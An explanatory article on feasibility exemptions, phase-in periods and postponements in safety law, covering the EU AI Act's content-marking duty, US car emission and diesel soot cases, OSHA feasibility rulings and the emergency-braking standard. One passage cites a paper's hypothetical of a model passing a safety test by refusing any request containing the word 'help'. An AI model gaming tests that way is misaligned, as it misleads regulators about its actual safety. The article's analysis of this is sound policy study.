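# Technical feasibility exemptions and phase-in periods in AI safety obligations

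## What feasibility exemptions and phase-in periods are

A feasibility exemption is a clause that excuses firms from a legal requirement, or defers it, because they cannot technically meet it yet. A phase-in period is the time between a rule's adoption and the date firms must comply with it, and it often varies by product. Lawmakers use both when they want to require technology that is still being developed. US car makers got such clauses for exhaust controls in the 1970s, vehicle makers and electricity companies got them for cybersecurity, and AI developers now have several in EU law. "Deferral" covers all the extra time firms get, whatever the legal route.

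The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content raises the question of what a company must do when no method of compliance works well. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies to "providers", roughly the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the EU market. They must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect where the content came from. A provider might use a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content itself, or metadata, which is information attached to the file. But a few sentences of plain text copied from a chat window have no file to carry metadata and little room for a watermark.

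In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the sentence imposing the duty to mark does not mention feasibility. The words "as far as this is technically feasible" appear in a separate sentence, which requires providers to make their marking solutions effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. That sentence also lets them take account of the type of content, the cost, and the state of the art, meaning the best generally acknowledged current technical practice. On a plain reading, a provider with a poor method must still use it, since the clause allows for weak marks but does not obviously allow a provider to omit them.

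Official guidance is a little less strict than that. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026), signatories must watermark plain text above 200 tokens (perhaps 150 English words, since a token is a word or a piece of one), even if the watermark is less reliable. They may restrict the detection tool to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, until better methods emerge. The Code treats watermarking text below 200 tokens as impossible at the current state of the art and requires nothing for it. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines allow real-time content, such as video games, to go unmarked where marking is not feasible, if the provider tells users within the experience instead.

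### The forms of deferral

The words "as far as this is technically feasible" are a feasibility qualifier. They limit the duty itself, so the provider doesn't have to apply for an exemption and no authority has to grant one. The provider judges for itself how far it can go, and learns that it misjudged only if a regulator later disagrees. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of official answers, gives maximum fines for breaches of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A qualifier has no end date, but it requires more of providers as methods improve, even if the law is never amended.

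The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, puts a similar limit on a ban. It prohibits AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the law's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so a provider can presumably comply with a filter that sometimes fails.

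With an exemption on application, a firm needs an authority's approval before it may depart from the rule. The EU's RoHS directive, which restricts lead, mercury and other hazardous substances in electrical equipment, works this way. Electronics makers can apply for an exemption where replacing a substance is scientifically or technically impracticable, and the European Commission grants or refuses it. The application has to cover possible substitutes and include a timetable for developing or adopting them. An exemption lasts at most five years for most equipment, though firms can seek renewal. Cybersecurity rules for the North American power grid have required more immediate action. An electricity company that cannot install a required safeguard has had to put another in its place, called a compensating measure.

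A suspension postpones a requirement already written into law. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) give a car maker one extra year to meet the 1975 emission standards, with a weaker interim standard in force during that year. The full standards would then take effect automatically.

The legislature grants the remaining forms to everyone at once, so nobody has to apply for them. The simplest is the phase-in period. The AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, but its bans on certain practices applied only from February 2025, and the general starting date for its other duties was August 2026.

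Grandfathering spares products that are already on the market. The Act places its heaviest product duties on high-risk systems, which are AI systems in uses such as hiring or credit. A high-risk system on sale before those duties begin stays outside them until its maker significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council specified that a provider that has lawfully sold even a single unit before the duties begin can go on selling units of the same type and model. Grandfathering can also be temporary. Providers with generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but systems launched after the August date got no grace period.

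Finally, a legislature can postpone a duty by passing a new law, as the EU did with the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the underlying obligations stay the same. The official reason for the delay was that standards, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late, which has little to do with technical impossibility. The postponement also grandfathered more systems, because the cut-off for existing systems moves with the start date. For example, a hiring tool that goes on sale in mid-2027 can now stay outside duties that would have covered it under the original timetable.

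| Form | A real clause | Who acts | How long it lasts | What the firm owes in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility qualifier | AI Act, Article 50(2): quality of marking | The provider judges, and a regulator may disagree later | No end date, but the demand rises with the state of the art | The best mark it can feasibly make |
| Exemption on application | RoHS directive, Article 5: hazardous substances in electronics | The firm applies and the Commission decides | Up to five years for most equipment, renewable | A study of substitutes and a timetable |
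| Suspension | US Clean Air Act of 1970, section 202(b)(5): 1975 car standards | The car maker applies and the EPA decides | One year | Good-faith effort beforehand, an interim standard meanwhile |
| Phase-in period | AI Act, Article 113: starting dates | The legislature, on adoption | Six months for the original bans, two years for the general date | Nothing |
| Grandfathering | AI Act, Article 111(2): existing high-risk systems | The legislature | Until a significant design change, or August 2030 at the latest for systems intended for public authorities | Nothing, while the design stays the same |
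| Postponement | Digital Omnibus, Article 1(40): high-risk duties | The legislature, by a new law | 16 months for stand-alone systems, 12 for AI in regulated products | Nothing |

Firms take on obligations in return for an exemption or extra time mainly when they have to apply for it, because the authority deciding the application can attach conditions. A legislature that gives a whole industry more time could also attach conditions, but usually doesn't. The Digital Omnibus calls for further work during the extra months from the Commission rather than from firms, and the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time.

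### Forcing a technology or waiting for one

The importance of a deferral clause depends on the kind of rule it softens. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes a technology-forcing rule as a standard that firms cannot meet with existing technology. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous US example, according to *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016). Congress set emission limits that no existing technology could meet and left firms to work out how to comply. Union Electric, a power company, objected that a state could shut a plant for missing a limit that no feasible commercial device could achieve, but the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1976. A rule of this kind almost needs some form of deferral, because it relies on an invention that may not arrive.

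A technology-following rule requires a method only after someone has shown that it works. California regulated car exhaust this way in the 1960s. Under a 1960 state law, a board tested control devices, which became compulsory on new cars only after the board had approved at least two. This approach carries almost no risk of demanding the impossible, but it gives a firm that would rather not fit the device a reason not to develop one. California avoided this problem partly by luck and partly by design, because outside companies stood to gain a guaranteed market. In 1964 the board approved four devices, all from firms outside the car industry. The car makers, which had said they could not have controls ready before the 1967 models, then had their own systems ready for the 1966 models.

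That episode suggests that, for any technology-following rule, it matters whether anyone other than the regulated firms can demonstrate the technology. If outsiders can, waiting for a demonstration may delay the rule by only a year or two, but otherwise the firms control when it starts to bind them.

The two kinds of rule overlap more than their labels suggest. In 1977 Congress told certain new industrial plants to use the "best available" technology, which sounds like following existing technology, yet Johnson credits the 1977 rules with spurring commercially viable scrubbers that remove around 90% of the sulphur from flue gas. Some engineers wanted limits that would tighten automatically as devices improved and became cheaper. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers in 1970–71, favoured a proposal to control pollutants "to the greatest degree feasible" for this reason.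 Congress mostly chose fixed numbers instead. The EU marking duty is closer to what Myers wanted, because it requires a mark now and the required quality rises with the state of the art.

Rules meant to force new technology can also fail to do so promptly. Gerard and Lave compare the emission standards with a 1969 US mandate for airbags. The EPA got catalytic converters, which clean exhaust chemically, into new cars, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and to how regulators carried out each mandate, rather than to complexity or cost. If they are right, a technology's late arrival is weak evidence that it could not have arrived sooner.

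### Two errors

Any system of deferrals can go wrong either by enforcing obligations that are impossible to meet or by excusing noncompliance that was avoidable.

If an authority enforces a requirement that providers cannot meet, it may push useful products off the market or get compliance in form only. For example, a provider ordered to watermark very short text could add a pattern that causes detectors to flag people's own writing as machine-made. If the authority instead excuses providers from a requirement they can meet, the harm continues for longer. This also penalizes firms that spent money on a solution, because their rivals get the same treatment without spending anything.

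Let p be the probability that firms can meet the requirement by the deadline, E the harm from enforcing it when they cannot, and X the harm from excusing them when they could have. Enforcing has the lower expected harm when (1 − p)E < pX, or p > E/(E + X). If wrongly enforcing does four times as much harm as wrongly excusing, the authority should enforce the deadline only when it thinks firms are more than 80% likely to meet it. Replacing a sales ban with a fine lowers E, and if E falls to equal X, the threshold drops to 50%. An interim standard or a compensating measure lowers X by keeping some protection for the public, which makes it safer to grant extra time.

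This leaves out two things. First, p depends on how hard firms try as well as on the technology, and they may try less if they expect a deferral. Second, the authority may not give both costs equal weight. A factory closure makes the news, but a device that was never built because no rule required it goes unnoticed, so officials probably lean towards granting time.

### Why AI duties make the problem sharper

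Estimating p is unusually hard for AI safety duties, first because the methods are immature. Marking AI-generated content is among the more concrete requirements of the AI Act, yet the Commission has identified no single technique that currently meets the Act's standards, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. Car emissions were easier in one respect. The standards set a limit in grams per mile and a test procedure, so an agency could test a vehicle to see whether it complied. Many AI safety duties have no agreed test of that sort, so disputes over whether a developer can comply get mixed up with disputes over what counts as compliance.

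Developers also hold most of the evidence. They know how their models behave before release, which safeguards they tried and what those cost. The outside inventors who helped California in 1964 could work on an ordinary car, but an outsider usually cannot test a new safeguard inside a company's unreleased model. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the EU Commission's AI regulator, can order companies it supervises to explain their systems and give access to them. It can also appoint independent experts and fine companies that supply misleading information. These powers would help it check a claim that a method failed, but they help less when the developer never tried the method, which is when an excuse would be undeserved.

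AI also changes faster than car technology did. Johnson recounts that the US limit on nitrogen oxides from cars fell from 3.1 to 0.07 grams per mile over roughly 30 years, and that one of the engine technologies behind the later cuts took well over a decade to mature. An agency could decide on a one-year suspension and expect little to change in that time. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a 16-month postponement spans several generations of models. Within months, a safeguard that nobody could build may become routine, or one that worked may fail against a new model. Grandfathering is also harder to apply, because it lasts only while the design stays the same. A provider that switches to a newer underlying model will have to work out, perhaps several times a year, whether the switch counts as a significant change.

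## How a rule defines "feasible"

People who agree on every technical fact about a requirement can still disagree about whether it is feasible, because the word leaves five choices open. It can refer to what firms can do now or what they could do by the deadline, and it can be judged against the best firm or a typical one. A rule may require every product to comply, or only enough products to meet basic demand. It may or may not take cost into account, and either side could have the burden of proof. Legislators rarely settle all five choices, so US courts have had to, most thoroughly in a few lawsuits about dust and exhaust around 1980.

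Two of those lawsuits concerned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which limits toxic substances in American workplaces. Its statute requires it to set the standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible", but doesn't define the phrase. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed OSHA's decision to lower the limit on lead in the air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. Employers had to meet the new limit through engineering controls, such as enclosed machines and exhaust ventilation, and better working practices, not respirators alone. In *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court settled a similar dispute over cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. The other main case, the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental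 Protection Agency* (1981), concerned soot from diesel cars.

### Now or by the deadline

In 1980 the EPA limited soot from diesel cars to 0.60 grams per mile for 1982 models and 0.20 for 1985 models. The 1985 limit depended on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that periodically burns off the soot it has caught. Nobody had built one that lasted the required 50,000 miles. In the best durability test reported to the EPA, a trap lasted 12,800 miles and caught about 55% of the soot. General Motors argued that any limit relying on such a device was premature.

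The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit anyway. The judges reasoned that if they demanded the certainty appropriate to existing technology, the agency could never set a limit until the technology was available. Instead, they asked the EPA to answer any theoretical objections to the device, identify the major steps that remained, and give "plausible reasons for believing that each of those steps can be completed" in time. The EPA and General Motors agreed that the remaining steps were finding a durable filter material, choosing a way to ignite the soot, and building a control to start the burning automatically. The judges found it enough that the EPA could point to several promising materials, rapid progress over the previous 18 months, and General Motors' own statement that production for 1985 was possible.

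A distant deadline makes a forecast less certain, but it gives engineers more time and lets the agency relax the rule before firms commit to production. The court therefore accepted weaker evidence than it had in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), when car makers were about to start building. In the lead case, OSHA had relied partly on a new wet process for extracting lead that existed only in the laboratory. Smelters had ten years to reach the final limit, with interim limits along the way, and the judges called this "perhaps the single most important factor supporting the feasibility of the standard".

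The forecast also depended on how much firms would spend. The EPA described the unsolved trap-oxidizer problems as "more a function of the resources allocated to the problem" than of any breakthrough. The court let the EPA assume a reasonable range of research investment, regardless of what the companies planned.

### The best firm or the typical one

Earlier courts had let OSHA impose a limit that only the most advanced plants had met, and only in some of their operations some of the time. In the case on OSHA's lead exposure standard, the D.C. Circuit required the agency to show a reasonable possibility that "the typical firm" could develop and install controls that would meet the limit "in most of its operations".

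The two ideas are compatible, because the best plant's results are evidence of what other plants could achieve. One lead refining plant had consistently kept the lead in its air between 50 and 100 micrograms. The judges accepted this as support for an industry-wide limit of 50, even though the plant had only come close to meeting it. They also tolerated isolated failures. OSHA conceded that workers would probably still need respirators for drossing (removing a hardened crust from molten lead), but the judges upheld its feasibility finding for smelters as a whole. Firms still had to install whatever controls they could for drossing.

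The test depends on what the typical firm *will be able* to do. Lead smelters had mostly relied on respirators and medical monitoring and had neglected measures as basic as vacuum sweeping, so their existing lead levels were poor evidence of what they could achieve.

### Every product or enough to meet demand

In 1979 the diesel Volkswagen Rabbit emitted 0.23 grams of soot per mile and the diesel Oldsmobile 350 emitted 0.84, so a limit of 0.20 required cuts of 13% and 76%. The EPA chose 0.20 because it predicted that even the dirtiest diesel could meet it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought this limit far too lenient. It cited the court's remark in *International Harvester* that car standards only had to leave enough cars to meet basic demand, even if some models disappeared. On that reading, the EPA could have set a stricter limit that the Rabbit could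 meet, even if the Oldsmobile could not.

The D.C. Circuit let the EPA keep its lenient approach, noting that Congress had wanted to give diesel technology a chance, but it did not hold that the statute required that approach. So an agency may have to choose between protecting every product and protecting the public's access to that kind of product, and its choice can lead to very different limits.

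Regulators can avoid part of the problem by setting separate limits. The EPA gave light diesel trucks a limit of 0.26 grams instead of 0.20. OSHA set the cotton dust limit at 200 micrograms for making yarn but 750 for weaving, where it doubted that engineering controls would work "even with massive expenditures by the industry". But a firm with a dirtier product then gets an easier rule. The EPA refused to set different limits for different diesel cars partly because stricter and more expensive requirements for the cleaner models would have helped the dirtier ones compete.

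### Whether cost counts

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the cotton textile makers' argument that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between a standard's costs and its benefits. It used the dictionary meaning of feasible, "capable of being done", and concluded that Congress had already placed workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. The Court noted that when Congress wanted an agency to weigh costs against benefits, it said so. The Flood Control Act of 1936, for instance, supported projects whose benefits exceeded their estimated costs.

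Under the cotton dust limit of 500 micrograms that the industry preferred, about 25% of yarn workers would have had at least the mildest grade of byssinosis. At 200 micrograms, the figure was about 13%. A cost-benefit test would have required OSHA to decide whether that reduction was worth the money, but under the feasibility test it only had to decide whether the mills could meet the limit. It rejected the union's proposal of 100 micrograms because it thought the industry technically incapable of meeting it.

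Cost can still make a rule infeasible. Under the lead decision, compliance costs must not threaten "the existence or competitive structure of an industry", though they may ruin some marginal firms. OSHA estimated that the main lead smelters would need $32 million to $47.2 million of capital, in 1976 dollars, to reach 100 micrograms, but it never estimated the extra cost of reaching 50. The judges accepted this largely because the smelters could pass their costs on.

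Other laws give cost a bigger role. In a case about hazardous vehicle emissions, the D.C. Circuit (2003) applied a Clean Air Act clause that requires the greatest reduction achievable with technology that "will be available", taking account of cost, noise, energy, safety and lead time. The EU rule on marking AI content also lists cost alongside technical feasibility, so a provider can presumably object to an expensive method without claiming that it is impossible.

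### Who has to prove it

The lead decision divides the burden of proof. OSHA must first show that the limit is feasible for the industry in general. It can point to technology already in use, or to an idea that firms could reasonably refine and install before the deadline, but it does not need to pick the method firms will use. This showing creates a presumption that firms can comply, and an employer who disagrees must prove otherwise.

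An employer can claim that compliance is infeasible by applying for a temporary variance, which usually lasts up to a year, or up to three with renewals. It can also raise infeasibility as a defence after OSHA cites it for a violation. An employer can argue that nobody in the industry can comply only if it is typical of the industry, or large enough to show that it has made all possible efforts. Even an employer who wins must reduce exposure as far as it can with engineering controls and use respirators to make up the difference. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) amended the wording of the rule to fit the decision.

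The judges also noticed a problem that affects any feasibility qualifier. Earlier OSHA standards had required only "feasible" engineering controls, so it was unclear how such a standard could ever be infeasible. The court answered that the agency must still justify a general presumption that the industry can meet the limit, and that each firm must do as much as technical knowledge and its own finances allow before it gets relief. Without a justified presumption, a qualifier mostly leaves firms to judge for themselves what is feasible.

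### Automatic emergency braking

American car makers and safety groups are now having much the same argument about automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when a crash is imminent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out the main requirements. New cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029, and small ones get another year.

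In June 2024, the manufacturers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. It called the technology impractical, according to CollisionWeek's *Vehicle Manufacturers Challenge New NHTSA Rule on Auto Braking* (2024). NHTSA changed little. HotHardware's *Automakers Lawsuit Seeks To Curb Dept Of Transportation's Emergency Braking Rules* reports that the group sued in January 2025, arguing that current technology could not meet the standard. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

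On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031, and the one for small manufacturers to September 2032. The agency was still inviting comments in early December 2026, so the 2029 deadline remained in force, although the announcement's title, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a finished decision. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

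Safety groups draw the opposite conclusion. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, calls the delay unnecessary because manufacturers already had more than five years and 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argues that NHTSA had already shown the standard was feasible, and that the five years were for bringing weaker systems up to it.

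Much of this disagreement is about which definition to use. The manufacturers' claim is about current technology and the test results cover typical cars now, while Consumer Reports treats the better systems as evidence of what the rest could do by 2029. The 90% figure is weaker than it sounds, because "some form" of braking includes systems that would fail the new tests. NHTSA's evidence for the delay is also weak by the standard of the diesel case, where the judges accepted a forecast after the best trap had lasted about a quarter of the required distance. A court would review the braking rule under a different statute, but similar evidence would be useful: how close the best models come, which problems remain, and how long each should take to fix. Evidence on false alarms would also be useful, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash, and NHTSA has asked for data on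 this.

### Measuring compliance

All five choices depend on someone being able to tell whether a firm has complied. The judges in the lead case said that nobody can know whether a standard is feasible "until we know exactly what it expects of employers". If there is no agreed way to measure compliance with a duty, exactly what it requires of firms remains unclear.

In 1970, Congress wrote numerical limits for three car pollutants into the Clean Air Act but none for soot, because nobody had a technique for measuring it. According to a Senate report, lawmakers expected measurement methods by 1972 and limits to follow. By 1977 the EPA had proposed only a smoke standard for heavy diesel vehicles, and its first soot limit for diesel cars applied to 1982 models. The lack of a measurement technique was a good reason to wait at first, but the wait lasted well past 1972.

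The shortage of agreed measurements is more general in AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues from about 2023, defines technical feasibility as the availability of "consensus technical and engineering solutions". It notes that goals such as fairness have several technical definitions, which can conflict, and that experts disputed whether anyone could reliably watermark text. This definition is much stricter than the one in the lead decision, which let OSHA rely on experimental methods and leave the choice to industry. If regulators had to wait for consensus, their rules could rarely force the development of new technology.

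*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no theory connects a deep-learning model's test results to its later behaviour in the way that physics connects a crash test to other crashes. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. In the paper's example, a regulator tests a talking toy with a list of requests, and every dangerous request on the list happens to contain the word "help". A model could pass by refusing any request with that word, and then answer a dangerous request that leaves it out. The paper concludes that high-risk uses should have human oversight, and that makers of lower-risk systems should define how their systems can fail and warn users.

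One reply is that this objection is mainly about whether a test shows that a system is safe, and feasibility is a narrower question. If a rule defines compliance as passing a particular test, firms and regulators can find out whether systems can pass it, even if the test is an imperfect guide to real use. The braking standard works this way, although many braking systems rely on software that has learned to recognise pedestrians from images. Regulators can also keep test items secret and change them often, which makes a shortcut like relying on the word "help" less likely to succeed. This doesn't give the guarantee that Stanovsky and colleagues want, and a firm might still spend its money on passing the test instead of making the system safer.

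Another reply is that statistics can partly replace theory. If testers draw a large random sample of ordinary cases, they can estimate how often a system fails without knowing why, as long as future cases resemble the sample. That seems adequate for measuring how often a detector finds a watermark after common edits. It is much less reassuring for rare catastrophic behaviour, or for attackers who look for cases the testers missed.

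The lead decision also offers some support for acting on incomplete knowledge. The judges refused to let workers suffer while OSHA waited for "the Godot of scientific certainty", and required only the best available evidence. But OSHA could at least measure lead in the air. The decision is therefore a good reason not to demand perfect measurement before any rule, but it does little to justify a duty for which no measurement exists. Human oversight has the same problem, because a regulator would still need to check how often the human reviewers catch mistakes.

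### One detector, several verdicts

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law will require detectors to find at least 80% of marked images and 80% of marked text that users have edited, starting in two years. A typical provider's detector already finds 90% of the images, so the dispute over feasibility is about text. The detector finds 55% of the edited text, up from 40% a year ago, and one rival already finds 82%. The typical provider could reach 80% immediately by storing a fingerprint of every passage it generates, but this would raise its running costs by a quarter.

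| Choice | Text requirement is feasible if... | Text requirement is infeasible if... |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Firms have until the deadline, and gains of 15 points a year take the typical detector to 85% | Firms must comply today with their existing detectors |
| Firm | The best provider is the yardstick, at 82% | The typical provider is the yardstick, at 55% |
| Products | The rival can serve most users if other text tools leave the market | Every text tool now on sale must be able to comply |
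| Cost | Providers only have to be able to afford the fingerprints, and customers will bear the extra cost | Benefits must exceed costs, and the extra detections are worth less than the fingerprints cost |
| Proof | The provider must prove that compliance is impossible, and the rival's 82% counts against it | The authority must prove that typical providers can comply, and the rival keeps its method secret |

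Under a test like the lead decision's, the authority would ask whether typical firms could comply by the deadline and whether the industry could survive the cost. The requirement would probably pass, though the authority should do more than extrapolate from past progress. Following the diesel case, it would identify what still limits the detector and explain why providers could overcome those limits within two years.

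The authority could also set separate minimums, say 80% for images and 50% for text, which the typical provider already meets. That would remove the dispute, along with most of the pressure to improve text marking. Or it could let providers average their results. With the same technology, a provider would then score 83% and pass if images made up 80% of the marked items, but score 72.5% and fail if the split were even.

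Even the 55% figure means little until the authority specifies the test. A detector that labels everything as AI-generated finds 100% of marked text, so the rule needs a limit on false alarms. It also needs a definition of "edited", because a detector might find 80% of passages in which users changed one word in twenty, but far fewer if they changed one in five. Whoever writes the test procedure can therefore change the verdict on feasibility without changing any of the five choices.

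## Who decides: the dispute over the 1975 US car emission standards

Even with an agreed definition and test, someone has to decide whether firms can comply, usually on incomplete evidence. For the 1975 car emission standards, the US Congress set the size of the cut itself and let the EPA decide whether car makers needed another year. It also had the National Academy of Sciences study the technology and assigned appeals to the D.C. Circuit. The EPA refused the extra year in May 1972, the court sent the refusal back in February 1973, and the EPA granted the year that April, so the whole decision took almost 13 months.

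### The four conditions

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the law allowed for 1970 models. The EPA translated this into limits of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles or five years. The EPA had 60 days to answer an application for the single one-year suspension. As Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, explained for the D.C. Circuit, the agency could grant it only if it found that:

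- the suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare;
- the industry had made all good-faith efforts to meet the standards;
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time; and
- neither the Academy's study nor other information before the EPA indicated that the technology was available.

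All four conditions had to hold, so the EPA could refuse a suspension if any one was not met. The Academy could in effect block a suspension by reporting that the technology existed, but it could not secure one by reporting that it did not.

Congress had some reason to be strict. In 1969 the Department of Justice had sued the four largest car makers for conspiring to delay emission controls. But the settlement made the EPA's job harder. According to the historian Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, it forbade the companies to share research on emission controls, and by the early 1970s nobody knew how far the technology had advanced.

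The National Academy of Sciences committee began work in June 1971. The Academy was under contract to the EPA but chose the committee's members itself. Eight panels of consultants supported the committee and visited car makers, catalyst suppliers, oil companies and government laboratories.

### What 500 test vehicles showed

Volvo applied for a suspension on 13 March 1972. International Harvester (which made light trucks), Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within about three weeks. The EPA held hearings in April and subpoenaed data from eight other vehicle makers and from suppliers of control devices. Vehicle makers had tested 384 vehicles and suppliers another 116. Only one of these 500, a Chrysler, met both limits, and none had run the required 50,000 miles.

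William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, did not think this settled the matter, because the tests were poor. Companies had often used other test procedures, adjusted engines without explaining why, and failed to repeat tests that gave surprising results. His staff therefore considered only the most promising system, a catalyst made with noble metals such as platinum, and tried to predict how cars with it would perform. They took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, by which point a new engine is broken in, and multiplied them by a "deterioration factor" to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles. They also made several adjustments.

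| What the EPA adjusted for | Effect on predicted emissions | What troubled the court |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol, which damages catalysts. Many companies had tested with lead-free fuel, but 1975 fuel would contain traces | Usually higher | The EPA derived the effect from disputed laboratory tests of Ford equipment and applied it to Chrysler too |
| Nitrogen oxides. Some test cars cut these more than the 1975 rules required, which raised the other two pollutants | Lower | Nothing specific |
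| Wear between 4,000 and 50,000 miles | Lower for Ford, although wear would normally raise emissions | The EPA did not explain why emissions should fall as a car aged |
| Differences between hand-built prototypes and production cars | Higher | Nothing specific |
| One replacement of the catalytic converter during the 50,000 miles | Lower | No car maker had tested a replacement, so the EPA had to assume its effect |

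Whether a car met the standard could depend on the assumed adjustment for wear. The EPA used an average factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, whereas the Academy had used 2.5. For a car that emits 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, roughly what the EPA calculated for the Chrysler, a factor of 0.80 gives 0.22 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, which is within the limit of 0.41, while a factor of 2.5 gives 0.68 grams, which exceeds it.

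General Motors had done little testing of noble-metal catalysts, so the EPA constructed a hypothetical car. It combined the untreated exhaust of a General Motors engine with the performance of converters made by Engelhard, a catalyst supplier, and tested mainly on Fords. The EPA based its prediction that the three big manufacturers could comply on one Ford, one Chrysler and this hypothetical General Motors car. On 12 May 1972, Ruckelshaus rejected all five applications because the companies had not shown that the technology was unavailable. He published the detailed method in July, after the companies had gone to court.

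### Two readings of the Academy's report

The Academy had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology "is not available at this time". It added that the larger manufacturers, given their rate of progress, might be able to produce qualifying cars if the EPA permitted catalyst replacement and other maintenance, ensured a supply of low-lead fuel, and averaged the emissions of production cars instead of requiring each one to pass.

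The refusal seemed to conflict with this, and in December 1972 the court ordered the EPA to explain itself. Ruckelshaus answered that the Academy's findings were generally consistent with his decision and that his rules already provided for catalyst replacement and low-lead fuel. He declined to rule on averaging, partly because new cars with fresh catalysts should emit less than they would at 4,000 miles, so each car could probably pass without averaging.

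The apparent conflict arose partly because the Academy had described technology as it stood in January 1972, while Ruckelshaus had to judge what firms could do for the 1975 model year. But the Academy had called success only possible and Ruckelshaus had called it probable, so his adjustments had to justify the stronger claim.

### Why the court sent the refusal back

The car makers lost their broadest argument, that "available" meant available when they applied. Congress knew that companies needed about two years to prepare a new model for production, and Leventhal saw no reason why all development had to stop before those two years began. A Ford vice-president had testified that the company could add proven new technology until November 1973. The EPA could therefore predict progress, but Leventhal distinguished "between prediction and prophecy" and required the agency to give reasons for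 trusting its prediction.

He then divided the burden of proof. The companies had to produce their test results, since they controlled that information, and show that the technology was more likely than not unavailable. They had done this with mostly failed tests on 500 vehicles. If the EPA wanted to override those tests with a calculation, it had to show that its method was reliable, because it had invented the method and knew most about it. The court found that the method relied on too many unexplained assumptions, departed from the Academy's approach without explanation and included no estimate of the margin of error. When the EPA argued that one working light bulb is enough to prove the principle of electric light, Leventhal replied that "we do not yet have one that has worked".

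The court also compared the harm from wrongly granting a suspension with the harm from wrongly refusing one. George Allen, the EPA official who chaired most of the hearings, had argued for refusing when in doubt. Companies would rely on a wrongly granted suspension and nobody could take it back, but after a wrong refusal they could reapply and the agency could relax the standard.

Leventhal thought Allen had this backwards. By the time a mistaken refusal became obvious, companies would have committed themselves to production, and relaxing the standards late would penalise the ones that had done most to comply. He also thought the EPA would never shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. A wrongly granted suspension seemed fairly harmless to him. The Academy had estimated that a year's delay would have little effect on total emissions, because the 1974 standards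 already required large cuts. If the 1975 cars were expensive or drove badly, people might even keep their older, dirtier cars for longer.

The court thought that wrongly enforcing the standards would do more harm (E) than wrongly excusing firms from them (X). Under the formula p > E/(E + X), the EPA therefore needed better than even odds that firms could comply, but the court did not say how much better.

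The estimate of X was arguably too low. The EPA's staff later compared the full standards with interim limits much tighter than those for 1974. They expected no measurable difference in carbon monoxide in 7 of the 25 regions that needed traffic controls to meet air quality standards, which suggests that people in the other 18 would have breathed somewhat dirtier air under the interim limits. The judges acknowledged that compromising on clean air would do symbolic harm, but answered that a limited "safety valve" makes it easier to enforce a strict rule the rest of the time. They also stressed that Congress had allowed a delay of only one year.

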